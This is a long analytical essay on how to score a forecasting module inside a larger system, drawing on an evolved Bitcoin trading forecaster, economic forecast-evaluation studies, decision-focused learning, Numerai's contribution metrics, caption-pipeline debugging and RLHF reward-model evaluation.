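A longer validation period reduces the effect of luck, and a test on fresh data with the same score reveals it, because luck does not carry over. That test usually won't reveal a flaw in the score itself, because the new data go through the same calculation. More data can even help the search exploit the flaw, by making the reward for doing so more reliable.

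Claude Code's search over trading code used profit after impact costs as its score. The winning strategy earned $340,326 on the test data, compared with $46,791 for the original system. This gain passed the usual check for luck, but most of it, though repeatable, was available to anyone willing to make larger trades. The winning strategy traded about nine times as much as the original system. By the formula for trade size, the original would have earned about $293,000 at that volume. The winning strategy's Sharpe ratio was also slightly lower, at 3.54 compared with 3.82.

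Similarly, in Claude Code's feature search, part of the gain in R-squared came from larger forecasts. That part persisted on the test data because the old forecasts were still too small in 2025. The correlation rose much less than R-squared, which revealed the effect of forecast size. Another year of data would not have revealed it.

A second measure does not help if it has the same flaw as the first. The IC, R-squared and simulated profit are all calculated from the same merged prices, so none of them can show that a forecaster is predicting false reversals. To detect that, a researcher would have to score the forecaster again on prices from a single exchange.

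## The case for scoring the whole system

A predictive measure can be precise and repeatable without being what the owner of a trading system wants. Owners want profit, and there is a serious argument that a search should aim for it directly:

1. The module exists to serve a decision.
2. Some forecasting errors cost that decision more than others.
3. A proxy metric ignores those costs.
4. A search should therefore score each candidate by the result of the decision.

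The Bitcoin forecaster clearly exists to serve a decision, because its forecasts go only to one trading rule. That claim is weaker for a module with many users, since an error that is harmless to one can be harmful to another. The claims about costs are partly empirical, and economists have tested them on interest rates, farm prices and currencies.

### Small errors and large profits

Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why profit-maximising firms buy professional forecasts when a naive model often does about as well by root-mean-squared error or mean absolute error. They argued that these measures may be a poor guide to a forecast's value, and tested the idea by trading on forecasts of US Treasury bill yields.

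Chan (2002), in *Survey vs Market Expectations of Treasury Bill Yields*, describes the test. The forecasts covered January 1982 to December 1987 and looked one to nine months ahead. They came from a professional service, a statistical time-series model, the yield curve, futures prices and simple assumptions, such as no change in yields. Leitch and Tanner used them to trade Treasury bill futures, whose price falls when yields rise, under four rules:

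- Sell if the forecast is for higher yields, and buy if it is for lower ones.
- Do the same, but take no position if the forecast is for no change.
- Trade only when the forecast direction is the opposite of the market's.
- Sell if the forecast yield is above the one that futures prices imply, and buy if it is below.

They found no significant correlation between root-mean-squared error and profit. Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, add that the correlation was often positive, meaning that forecasters with larger errors tended to earn more. Directional accuracy, the share of forecasts that get the direction of change right, was significantly correlated with profit.

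This is partly because three of the four trading rules use only the direction of the forecast, which puts a measure that also counts its size at a disadvantage. The result is good evidence that a measure should match the rule that uses the forecasts, but weaker evidence for using profit itself as the score, since directional accuracy is also a proxy. With only six or seven forecasting systems, a correlation at any one horizon would have to be at least 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

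Later work by Batchelor, which Chan also describes, did find a significant relationship between the rankings by squared error and by profit, except in the period before the forecasts' release. Batchelor suggested that Leitch and Tanner had missed it because they studied few forecasters and included a consensus forecast and a no-change forecast. A no-change forecast can have a small error but gives a trader no direction to follow.

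Chan's own results are closer to Leitch and Tanner's. From 1984 to 1992, the monthly Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters predicted Treasury bill yields less accurately than an assumption of no change, but its longer-range forecasts contained information that a trader could have used to profit in the futures market.

Acar (1993) shows in *Economic evaluation of financial forecasting* that minimising the mean squared error is sufficient but not necessary to maximise expected returns. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the true average return given what the forecaster knows, and its sign is the best direction to trade. If the trading rule uses only direction, any other forecast with the same sign earns just as much. But forecasters usually don't know the true process, and in that case a change that lowers the squared error can also lower returns.

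Directional accuracy also has limits. Dorfman and McIntosh simulated a year of daily trading 5,000 times for each level of accuracy, using 1988 prices. A trader who was right on 55% of days would have lost about $1,700 on one corn contract but made about $6,400 on one soybean contract. The cost of a trade was similar, but soybean prices moved by more dollars, so a correct forecast was worth more. *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading* (2015), which covers 45 currency pairs, reports that profit was more strongly correlated with directional accuracy than with the size of the error, but it also shows that getting the direction right is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade. For example, a trader who borrows in one currency at 1% and lends in another at 5% still makes money if the second currency falls by 2%.

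### Choosing forecasters by their past profits

Dorfman and McIntosh also tested profit as a selection score, which is closer to what a search does. They took three sources of hog price forecasts: an economic model, a time-series model and two university experts. In each of 64 quarters, they chose the source that had scored best over the previous four and traded one futures contract on its forecast. Selecting by mean squared error gave an average profit of $341 a quarter, and selecting by past profit gave $669.

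Dorfman and McIntosh then tried a score that subtracts a penalty for risk from the expected profit. The resulting values ranged from $669 to $911, depending on how strongly the trader disliked risk. All of these scores depend on the trading rule. Dorfman and McIntosh regard this as an advantage, because a forecast's value to its buyer depends on how the buyer uses it.

Quarterly profits had a standard deviation of about $2,100, so each average over 64 quarters has a standard error of about $260. If the two sets of profits were independent, the gap between $341 and $669 would be only 0.9 times its standard error. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, since both methods must often have followed the same forecaster, but the experiment is suggestive at best.

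### Counting the cost of each mistake

Granger and Pesaran (1996), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation*, propose judging forecasts by their average realised value to the decision-maker. They develop the idea in *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, partly through problems with two states and two actions.

Such a problem makes the claim about costs easy to check. Suppose an event occurs in a share π of cases. Taking precautions gains b if the event occurs and loses c if it does not. A forecaster gives a warning in a share H of the cases where the event occurs, and in a share F of those where it does not. Someone who acts on every warning gains, on average,

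πbH − (1 − π)cF

A common proxy in weather forecasting is the Kuipers score, H − F. It is proportional to the average gain if πb equals (1 − π)c, and can otherwise give the wrong ranking. Let the event occur in a fifth of cases, and let c be 1:

| Forecaster | H | F | Kuipers score | Gain if b = 4 | Gain if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent warnings | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Rare warnings | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

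The Kuipers score ranks the forecasts as the user whose precautions gain 4 would, but not as the user whose precautions gain 2 would. In *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, Granger and Machina make the general point that a decision-maker's preferences, opportunities and constraints all affect how forecasts compare.

A proxy metric therefore assumes particular costs for errors. If the owner knows π, b and c, a weighted proxy can include them, and here it would equal the gain exactly. This weakens the argument that the module should be scored by the final result because errors have different costs. The argument is stronger when the costs are too complicated to write down, as they are when earlier trades affect the cost of later ones.

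### Training a forecaster on its decisions

Decision-focused learning applies the argument to training as well as evaluation. Its best-known method comes from Elmachtoub and Grigas (2022), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*. A program forecasts costs, such as travel times, then chooses the action with the lowest forecast cost. The loss is the extra cost of that action compared with the best one:

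loss = actual cost of the chosen action − actual cost of the best action

Suppose two routes actually take 30 and 35 minutes. A forecast of 33 and 32 minutes is nearly right, but the driver takes the slower route and loses five minutes. If the forecast is 50 and 60 minutes, it is far too high, but the driver still takes the faster route and loses no time. The first forecast therefore has a much lower squared error than the second but a higher decision loss.

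The decision loss is hard to use in training because it is flat almost everywhere and then jumps. Changing the first forecast from 33 and 32 to 32.6 and 32.4 brings it closer to the right decision but leaves the loss at five minutes. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a substitute called SPO+, which changes gradually. With two routes it simplifies to

SPO+ loss = max(0, d − 2d̂)

where d is the actual advantage of the faster route and d̂ its forecast advantage. When d is 5, the SPO+ loss is 7 for a forecast advantage of −1, 5 for a forecast of no difference, and 0 for a forecast advantage of 2.5 or more. A learning algorithm can follow this slope toward the correct decision. Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that, under certain conditions on the distribution of costs, the forecasts that minimise SPO+ on average also minimise the decision loss.

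### When the model has the wrong shape

Whether decision-focused training helps depends largely on whether the forecasting model can represent the truth. Suppose a signal takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and a trader buys a fixed amount whenever the forecast return is positive. The model can only draw a straight line:

| Signal | Actual average return | Least-squares line | Line chosen for profit |
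|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01% | −0.025% | −0.03% |
| 1 | −0.01% | +0.02% | −0.01% |
| 2 | +0.08% | +0.065% | +0.01% |

The least-squares line has about a quarter of the squared error of the line chosen for profit, but it makes the trader buy when the signal is 1, which loses money on average. The line chosen for profit avoids this mistake and earns 14% more. It does so by forecasting the largest return badly, which doesn't reduce profit under this rule.

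If the model could give each signal value its own forecast, least squares would find all three averages given enough data, and the trader would make the right decision each time. Decision-focused training could not improve on that and might learn more slowly. Squared error uses the size of every return to estimate the average, whereas the decision loss is the same for all forecasts that lead to the same action.

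Two theoretical papers confirm this intuition. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2022) shows that, in problems like the choice of route, fitting the forecaster separately can approach the best possible decisions much faster than training on the decision loss, provided the model can represent the truth and near-ties between actions are not too common. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) extends the comparison to a broad class of nonlinear problems. Separate estimation was better across the whole distribution of losses, not only on average, when the model was correct and there was enough data, but training on the decision did better when the model was incorrect.

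A linear formula for Bitcoin returns is almost certainly wrong, which is a reason to score it by the decisions it leads to. But the returns are also very noisy. When forecasts remove only 0.3% of the squared error, a search may need a great deal of data before the advantage of a decision-based score exceeds its extra sampling error.

### Fixed constants and optimised decisions

Unlike the Bitcoin search, these methods normally solve the decision problem afresh for each forecast, so every forecaster gets the best action its forecasts imply. A perfect forecaster therefore always has zero loss. In route planning, doubling every forecast travel time would not change the chosen route.

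When the trading rule's constants are fixed, a perfect forecaster can earn less than a poor one. Suppose that k and σ are 1 and λ is 4 in the earlier rule, which holds k·f dollars and pays costs that grow with the square of the position. A forecaster who predicts every return exactly loses an average of 1, because the positions are too large. One who reports a quarter of each return earns an average of 0.125. A search scored by this profit would discard the perfect forecaster, although reducing k to 1/4 would have let it earn the same 0.125.

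In *Decision-Based Forecast Evaluation of UK Interest Rate Predictability*, Hall, Lee and Sirichand (2010) show how a decision-based comparison can avoid this problem. Their investor divides money between one-month Treasury bills and longer ones. For each forecasting model, they compute the division that maximizes expected utility, then compare the resulting wealth. They found that statistical and decision-based criteria led to partly different conclusions about whether interest rates were usefully predictable. The investor pays no transaction costs, which makes the best division much easier to calculate than the best settings of the Bitcoin rule.

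The theory of decision-focused learning therefore supports scoring a forecaster by the result of a well-chosen decision, but gives much less support to scoring it by profit when the pipeline's constants were chosen for another forecaster.

### Improvements that survive retraining as losses

Adjusting the rest of the system does not guarantee that a better module will help. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call an update a self-defeating improvement if the module gets better by its own test but a later model gets worse, even after retraining. They split the later model's excess error into three parts:

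- **Upstream error** comes from what the first module's output leaves out or distorts. Even an ideal later model could not recover it.
- **Downstream approximation error** arises when the ideal later model is not of the permitted type.
- **Downstream estimation error** arises when training on limited data fails to find the best permitted model.

An improved module can increase any of these. In one of their illustrations, the first model predicts the position of points on a plane, and a linear classifier then separates two classes with a straight line. The true boundary between the classes is curved, but the first model's errors happen to make them easier to separate with a line. A new version predicts the positions more accurately and loses this advantage, so the classifier does worse even after retraining. In a second illustration, the classifier can draw the necessary curve but has only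 six training examples, too few to find it.

Both problems can affect a trading system. Retuning eight constants cannot help if a new forecaster needs a different kind of rule, and one year of data may be too little to find good settings.

Wu and colleagues also tested a system of the kind used in self-driving cars. One model compares the images from two cameras and estimates disparity, the shift in an object's position between them. The system converts disparity into distance, and further models use the result to detect cars and pedestrians. The old disparity model minimised the error in distance, and the new one minimised the error in disparity itself. The average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. Wu and colleagues then retrained two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, and measured their average precision, for which higher is better:

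| Detection in three dimensions | Old disparity model | New disparity model | Perfect disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

It is fairly clear that car detection dropped because the new model, though more accurate within 20 metres, was less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were. Distance equals a constant divided by disparity, so the distance error caused by a small disparity error grows with the square of the distance, and is 16 times as large at 40 metres as at 10. In the three-part split, this counts as an upstream error.

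The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new disparity estimates were better. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisier images of distant pedestrians had disrupted the detectors' training. When they trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new disparity model scored higher with both types of detector, 34.20 to 30.53 and 46.14 to 44.10.

That comparison slightly overstates the new model's advantage, because the change in training lowered Point-RCNN's score with the old model. When each disparity model is used with whichever training method suits it better, Point-RCNN scores 34.42 with the old model and 34.20 with the new one, practically a tie. Frustum PointNet still scores higher with the new model. The differences for cars are only about one point, and Wu and colleagues give no margins of error, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

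The experiment supports testing the whole system before installing a new module. It also shows how important the choice of proxy is. The old disparity model scored worse on disparity, but it was trained to minimize error in distance, which was closer to what the car detectors needed.

### Forecasters that share a portfolio

A system can also perform worse when one module becomes too similar to another. Wu and colleagues describe a case in which two models supply different information to a third. An update makes the weaker model more accurate but identical to the stronger one, so the third model loses information it used to receive.

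The same can happen with return forecasts. Suppose two uncorrelated forecasts have correlations of 0.10 and 0.12 with returns. The best combination of the two has a correlation of √(0.10² + 0.12²), or 0.156. Replacing the weaker forecast with a copy of the stronger one raises that forecast's correlation from 0.10 to 0.12 but lowers the combination's from 0.156 to 0.12. Selecting forecasts by information coefficient would therefore favor a change that lowers the score of the whole portfolio.

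The hedge fund Numerai faces this problem because it combines stock forecasts from many outside data scientists and pays them according to their results. In 2022 it introduced a measure called True Contribution, which estimated how the return of its optimised portfolio would change if one forecaster's predictions had slightly more weight. This was close to an end-to-end metric because it included the portfolio optimiser and its constraints.

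In 2024 Numerai replaced it as a basis for payment with Meta Model Contribution. To calculate this score, Numerai removes the part of a forecaster's predictions that the combined forecast already contains, then measures how well the rest matches the stocks' later results. An exact copy of the combined forecast would score zero. The new measure is a compromise. It still depends on the other forecasters, because it captures the overlap between forecasts, which is one important feature of the whole system, but it leaves out the portfolio optimiser.

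### Finding the module at fault

A poor result from the whole system does not show which module caused it. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied this problem in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), using a program that captions images. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the image, a language model turns them into 500 possible captions, and a reranker picks the best. Only 57.8% of the captions for 1,000 test images were satisfactory.

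Nushi and colleagues paid people online to correct the output of one component at a time. They put each correction back into the running system and asked people to judge the new captions:

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the visual detector to offer the largest improvement, but correcting the reranker helped more. Some corrections did harm. Fixing only the detector's list of activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions to 57.1%. In one case, a caption got worse after workers removed a false word from the list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, because the language model assigned such a bear a low probability and described a person instead.

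This method measures the final result, in line with the case for end-to-end scoring, but it needs several controlled runs to identify which component is at fault. The corrections are also close to perfect, so a real improvement to a component may raise the final score much less.

A further difficulty is that the forecaster's contribution depends on the rest of the system. In the Bitcoin results, switching to the new forecaster lowered test profit with the default constants but raised it with retuned ones.

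### Reward models and the language models they train

Language-model developers face a similar choice of score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer in a pair they will prefer. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. The reward model is the module, and the quality of the finished language model is the end-to-end result. Because every training run is expensive, developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of answers or pairs they rank correctly.

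Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that this proxy can fail badly. Training also depends on reward variance, which measures how far apart the rewards are for answers that the language model is likely to give. If those answers all receive nearly the same reward, the algorithm has almost no slope to follow, even if their order is perfect. The minimum training time grows at least in proportion to

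(reward variance)^(−1/3)

so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold.

They proved, for a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. This is an extreme case, but they found a milder version in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, where training on an imperfect substitute with higher variance could give better results than training on the true reward.

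Multiplying every reward by ten would also increase the variance, but developers commonly normalise rewards, which removes such differences in scale. The remaining differences in variance depend on the language model. A reward model may separate excellent answers from terrible ones but barely distinguish the mediocre answers that a particular language model usually writes. Razin and colleagues proved that the best reward model for one language model can therefore be a poor choice for another.

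In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about accuracy, at least for some uses. They tested more than 100 reward models on their benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones. Accuracy correlated strongly with results in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. That task uses only the ranking of the answers, which is what accuracy measures.

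For training, the benchmark was helpful but less reliable. Results could be much worse when the reward model and the language model came from different families, so choosing the reward model with the highest score did not ensure a good outcome. Before a full training run, developers can check for one cause of poor results by sampling answers from the language model and measuring the variance of their rewards. This check is still a proxy, but it uses the language model they will train.

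## Ways to separate a module's merit from its trading rule

A forecaster's profit depends on its trading rule. Researchers can limit how much the rule affects which forecaster they choose by rescaling the forecasts, retuning the rule for each candidate, scoring each candidate under many rules, searching on a proxy and checking profit later, or evolving the forecaster and the rule together. Several of these methods work well together.

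### Rescaling the forecasts

The method that needs the least computation, almost none, is to give every candidate's forecasts the same standard deviation before the trading rule uses them. In the Bitcoin system, a researcher would divide each candidate's forecasts by their own standard deviation and multiply them by the old forecaster's standard deviation, 0.0000322. The fee threshold would then be 1.55 standard deviations for every candidate.

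The Bitcoin rule already divides by the forecasts' standard deviation when it sizes positions, so rescaling would neutralise only the fee threshold.

The other constants would still matter, because their best values depend on properties of the forecast that rescaling doesn't change. The best distance between an order and the mid price depends on how quickly the forecast loses its value, and the best settings for the inventory brake and the position cap depend on how long forecasts keep pointing the same way.

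A common scale can also hide real improvement. If a correctly scaled forecaster doubles its correlation with returns, its forecasts should double in size and exceed the fee more often, but a common scale removes that advantage. Calibration preserves it by regressing past returns on the forecasts and multiplying the forecasts by the slope. The calibrated forecasts have a standard deviation of ρσ, where ρ is their correlation with returns and σ is the standard deviation of returns, so better forecasts stay larger.

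The 2024 correlations show what calibration would do to the old forecaster and the one with Claude Code's features:

| | Old forecaster | Claude Code's forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast scale | 0.000032 | 0.00017 |
| Calibrated forecast scale | 0.00016 | 0.00022 |
| Fee threshold after calibration, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The ratio between the two scales falls from 5.4 to 1.4, and the remaining difference reflects the better correlation. However, the old forecaster would now trade far more often under the default constants, perhaps unprofitably. Calibration makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the constants right for either forecaster. Kvasiuk and colleagues report no backtest with rescaled forecasts, so it is unclear how much of the evolved forecasters' poor test profit came from scale alone.

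The slope or standard deviation should come from training data, because a live system has no access to next month's forecasts. Recalculating it every few days would make forecasts equally large in quiet and volatile periods, even when volatile periods justify larger ones.

Profit and predictive measures can also disagree for reasons other than scale. They disagreed in Chen and colleagues' Tokyo test even though the portfolios used only the ranking of the forecasts.

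### Retuning the rule for every candidate

Retuning runs a program for each candidate to look for the most profitable values of all the adjustable constants. The resulting profit, an estimate of V\*, becomes the candidate's score.

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they compare optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's weights during training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that the ranking of optimizers can easily flip if one setting is not at its best value. Giving every optimizer the same settings is also unfair, because the best values differ markedly between optimizers.

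van Stein, Vermetten and Bäck (2024), in *In-the-loop Hyper-Parameter Optimization for LLM-Based Automated Design of Heuristics*, built retuning into an evolutionary search. A language model writes an algorithm and lists its adjustable numbers with their permitted ranges. A separate tuning program tries different values on some of the test problems, and the tuned algorithm then receives its score on the full set. On 24 standard optimisation problems, the algorithms scored between 0.25 and 0.50 with the language model's own numbers, and between 0.45 and 0.52 after tuning. Much of the apparent difference between candidates therefore came from their constants.

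Tuning each candidate used the equivalent of five to ten full evaluations. With the same total number of evaluations, the search with tuning still did better than its rivals on the 24 standard problems and on a route-planning task. On a bin-packing task, it did worse than both rivals after 1,000 evaluations. Retuning can therefore use up evaluations that would be better used on new candidates.

Retuning for each candidate would take much longer in the Bitcoin system. The feature search took about 39 seconds per program, and the joint search, which also ran a backtest, took about 78. If the backtest accounts for the extra 40 seconds or so, running 120 trials for each of 775 candidates would take about 43 days on the same equipment, compared with 8.5 hours for the original search. Fewer trials might be enough, since Kvasiuk and colleagues report that about half of the improvement from retuning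 came in the first 30 trials, which were random.

They left retuning out of the search mainly because it could fit noise, which they expected to favour programs with many adjustable numbers. Instead, the language models changed the constants in the trading code along with its logic.

The worry about complicated programs is weaker for a feature search. Every candidate would use the same trading rule with the same eight constants, so none would gain extra parameters to tune. Lucky fits would still raise scores, but this matters only if some candidates benefit more than others. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) ranked eight model architectures in 30 runs. Tuning them on the test data raised all their scores by nearly the same amount and did not change which one ranked first.

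Trading data are much noisier, and the Bitcoin results don't look like a uniform shift. Retuning raised the Sharpe ratio of MadEvolve's forecaster by 1.70 in 2024 and 1.68 in the test period, but most of the old forecaster's gain disappeared on the test data. Two forecasters are weak evidence, but a search that compared them by their retuned 2024 ratios would have overrated the old one.

One solution is to tune and score on different data, for example by choosing constants on the first half of 2024 and measuring profit on the second. Constants that did well on the first half by luck would then have no advantage in the score. But the scoring period is shorter, which makes the score noisier.

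Some forms of retuning that need less compute do not suit this problem. In the cosmology version of MadEvolve, Li, Zang and Münchmeyer offered a method that tunes each number once, when it first appears in a program, and then freezes it. The tuning can use as few as ten evaluations. In a feature search, this method would never retune the trading rule, because the rule's constants are in the program from the start.

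The system in *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026) can tune each successful program after the run that produced it, so that a good idea isn't discarded because of badly chosen parameter values. A trading researcher could use even less computation by retuning only the 20 candidates that score best on a proxy metric. That would take 2,400 backtests, or a little over a day at 40 seconds each.

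### Scoring under many trading rules

A forecaster's profit under its best trading rule matters most to someone who will retune the rule. If several rules will use the forecasts, or nobody has chosen a rule yet, average performance across many rules may be more useful.

Merchant, Guthrie and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Financial World Modeling*, tested this on US stocks. They compared 18 ways of training a model to summarise recent market data, and used the summaries to forecast returns over 15 minutes. The evaluation covered 32 months between 2008 and 2025. They turned the forecasts into portfolios using different combinations of choices about which stocks to consider, which of those to hold, how to weight them, how to model risk and how often to trade.

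They also varied trading costs. The quoted half-spread is half the gap between the best prices to buy and to sell, and a trader may pay all of it or only part. With six cost levels and 408 set-ups at each, there were 2,448 combinations. The table gives the results for five of the levels:

| Share of half-spread paid | Correlation of rank IC with average Sharpe ratio | Average correlation within one set-up | Effect of trading frequency on Sharpe ratio |
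|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.92 | 0.52 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.49 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.41 | 11.9 |
| 70% | 0.64 | 0.36 | 17.2 |
| 100% | 0.46 | 0.29 | 24.7 |

At every cost level, the rank IC agreed better with a method's average Sharpe ratio than with its ratio in a single set-up, because averaging partly cancels out the peculiarities of individual set-ups. The last column shows how much the Sharpe ratio changed with the choice of how often to trade. This change became very large as costs rose. Merchant and colleagues call a Sharpe ratio "a property of the harness as much as of the forecast", where the harness is the backtest set-up. They use rank IC as their main measure and portfolio results as a check.

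The case for rank IC is weaker at realistic costs. In earlier measurements, traders who sent orders directly to the market paid between 55% and 88% of the half-spread. When traders pay 70% of the half-spread, rank IC's correlation with the average Sharpe ratio is 0.64, so it explains only about two-fifths of the variation between methods. When they pay the full half-spread, the correlation is 0.46, which with 18 methods just misses significance at the usual 5% level.

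An average also depends on which rules it includes. Some of the 408 set-ups trade at every opportunity, which few people would do while paying the full spread. Giving every set-up equal weight is a choice, like the choice of thresholds in a general-purpose forecasting score. An owner who knows roughly how the system will trade should give more weight to rules that trade in a similar way.

Researchers in cooperative coevolution, which evolves the parts of a system in separate populations, have long had to score one part with many partners. *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity* (2017) places each agent in several random teams, because a poor agent is unlikely to get strong teammates every time. *Cooperative Coevolution versus Monolithic Evolutionary Search for Semi-Supervised Tabular Classification* (2026) pairs each candidate with the best current partner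 and R random ones, then keeps the highest score. If the two populations have N_A and N_B members and each pairing needs K tests, the number of tests per generation is proportional to

(N_A + N_B)(R + 1)K

so adding four random partners to the best one makes each generation five times as expensive. *Sustainable Cooperative Coevolution with a Multi-Armed Bandit* (2013) mentions an earlier method that adds to a candidate's score an estimate of its reward with ideal partners. That estimate plays the same role as V\*.

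The winner can depend on how the researcher combines the scores. In the earlier example, the old forecaster earned 5 with one sizing constant and 3.75 with another, while the new forecaster earned 0 and 20. The new forecaster has the better average and maximum, but the old one has the better minimum. The maximum suits an owner who will retune the trading rule, and the average suits a forecaster with many possible users. The minimum suits someone who can't retune the rule and wants protection against an unsuitable one.

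For the Bitcoin feature search, testing each candidate under 20 sets of constants would take about a week. The average result would be less sensitive to one lucky combination than the best of 120 trials. But all 20 backtests would use the same days, so they would not replace a longer validation period.

### Searching on a proxy and checking profit later

The feature search by Kvasiuk and colleagues used predictive measures to find candidates and calculated retuned profit only for the winner. Zhao and Sha (2026) come closest to testing this approach directly in *GoAnt*, a system that searches for formulas to predict Chinese stock returns. They used two kinds of data from 2023 to 2026: daily prices and volumes, and intraday snapshots of the order book, which lists offers to buy and sell.

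Zhao and Sha start from what they call the execution trap. A formula can have a strong rank IC and still lose money once a trader pays the full spread, especially with the order-book data. Even so, they did not make net return, the return after costs, the target of the search. The search maximises

S = t · max(0, 2p − 1)

where t is a t-statistic for the rank IC, adjusted for the number of formulas tried, and p is the share of days on which the IC is positive. A formula with a t-statistic of 10 scores 6 if its IC is positive on 80% of days, but only 2 if it is positive on 60%.

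This score excludes turnover. The system groups formulas by six traits, including turnover and the typical spread of the stocks they trade, and keeps the best formula in each group. A high-turnover formula that predicts slightly better but costs more to trade therefore does not displace a low-turnover one. According to the main text, net return serves only as a later check.

In the comparison run, Zhao and Sha kept the grouping and replaced S with net return. Both versions used the same data and evaluator, with 500 evaluations per run, and the results are averages over five runs. Zhao and Sha counted the formulas whose S was above the 95th percentile for random formulas, leaving out any that were too similar to one already counted. The quality-weighted yield gives more weight to formulas further above that threshold.

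| | Prices and volumes, search on S | Prices and volumes, search on net return | Order book, search on S | Order book, search on net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct good formulas | 34 | 11 | 37 | 8 |
| Quality-weighted yield | 41.8 | 9.9 | 47.6 | 6.8 |
| Best S | 7.62 | 4.87 | 7.84 | 4.12 |
| Correlation among good formulas | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

Searching on S yielded more than four times as much as searching on net return with prices and volumes, and seven times as much with the order book. Random search yielded 6.5 and 5.5, respectively, so searching on net return was only slightly better than chance with the order-book data. Zhao and Sha blame the irregular way trading costs affect net return. This problem differs somewhat from the Bitcoin one, where the constants also suited an older forecaster.

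These gaps seem too large to be an accident of five runs, but the yield is based on S, which one search maximised and the other ignored. The experiment therefore shows that net return is a poor guide to formulas with a high S, not that S is a better guide to profit. Zhao and Sha publish no net returns for either search, and their test on later data leaves out the search on net return. Comparing both sets of formulas by net return on that later data would be much more informative.

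The role of profit in the main search is also unclear. According to the text, returns play no part at that stage, but the supplement lists a positive net return among the conditions every formula must meet to enter the collection. If the list is right, the main search ranked formulas by S after removing those that lost money. That would still be a sensible design, but profit would have influenced the search from the start.

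This kind of profit check is a simple form of multi-objective evaluation. Yu and colleagues recommend such evaluation because any single score, including net return, is noisy.

Retuning before the check avoids rejecting a forecaster only because the old constants do not suit it. The proxy could still lead the search to candidates that all fail. GoAnt's groups reduce this risk by keeping some low-turnover formulas even when higher-turnover ones have a higher score.

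### Evolving the features and the rule together

The last method scores the module and the trading rule together instead of separately. In Kvasiuk and colleagues' joint search, each proposal from the language models could rewrite the feature program, the whole trading rule, or both. For each of 743 programs, the system refitted the ridge regression, ran the trading rule on its forecasts and scored the result by 2024 profit after fees and market impact. The search took about 16 hours, and the best program appeared four generations before the end.

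The winner used 79 features and a substantially different rule. The rule added 0.045% to its estimate of trading costs, nine times the original fee threshold, and raised the estimate further as its position grew. For strong forecasts, it took disproportionately large positions and placed orders closer to the mid price. A search limited to features could not have made any of these changes to the rule.

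| What the search could change | Test profit | Test Sharpe ratio | Test profit as a share of 2024 profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original system) | $47,000 | 3.82 | 57% |
| Position sizing | $271,000 | 4.45 | 51% |
| Order placement | $1,205,000 | 5.12 | 54% |
| Position sizing and order placement | $473,000 | 5.11 | 49% |
| Features and the whole trading rule | $724,000 | 5.65 | 39% |

The joint search had the highest test Sharpe ratio but kept the smallest share of its 2024 profit. Part of the drop is due to the shorter test period, which has 283 days, while 2024 had 366. A system that earned the same amount every day would have kept 77%. Per day, the joint system kept about half of its profit, the systems with only an evolved rule kept 63% to 70%, and the original kept 73%. Kvasiuk and colleagues see the joint system's low share as a sign that a larger search space leads to more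 overfitting as well as more real discoveries.

The joint system's lead in Sharpe ratio is also small. It beat the order-placement search by 0.53, which is about a third of the standard error of that difference if the two errors are independent. It did slightly worse on another measure of risk, with a test profit about 10 times its largest loss from a peak, compared with about 12 times for the searches limited to position sizing or order placement. Claude Code's features reached a Sharpe ratio of 5.27 with the original rule and eight retuned constants, so most of the gain may not have required rewriting the rule.

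Letting the search change more parts does not always help, either. Searching over position sizing and order placement together gave almost the same Sharpe ratio as searching over order placement alone, but less than half the profit. In the joint search, the best score in a generation sometimes fell close to zero, probably because a change to one part disrupted the other. Kvasiuk and colleagues saw fewer of these drops when the features could change too, and suggest that features gave the search more ways to improve.

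A joint search can still score new forecasts with a trading rule that doesn't suit them, because a proposal that changes only the features inherits its parent program's rule. A language model can change the rule's constants in the same proposal, but it has to guess their values. Joint search needs only one backtest per candidate, far fewer than full retuning, because it doesn't look for the best constants each time.

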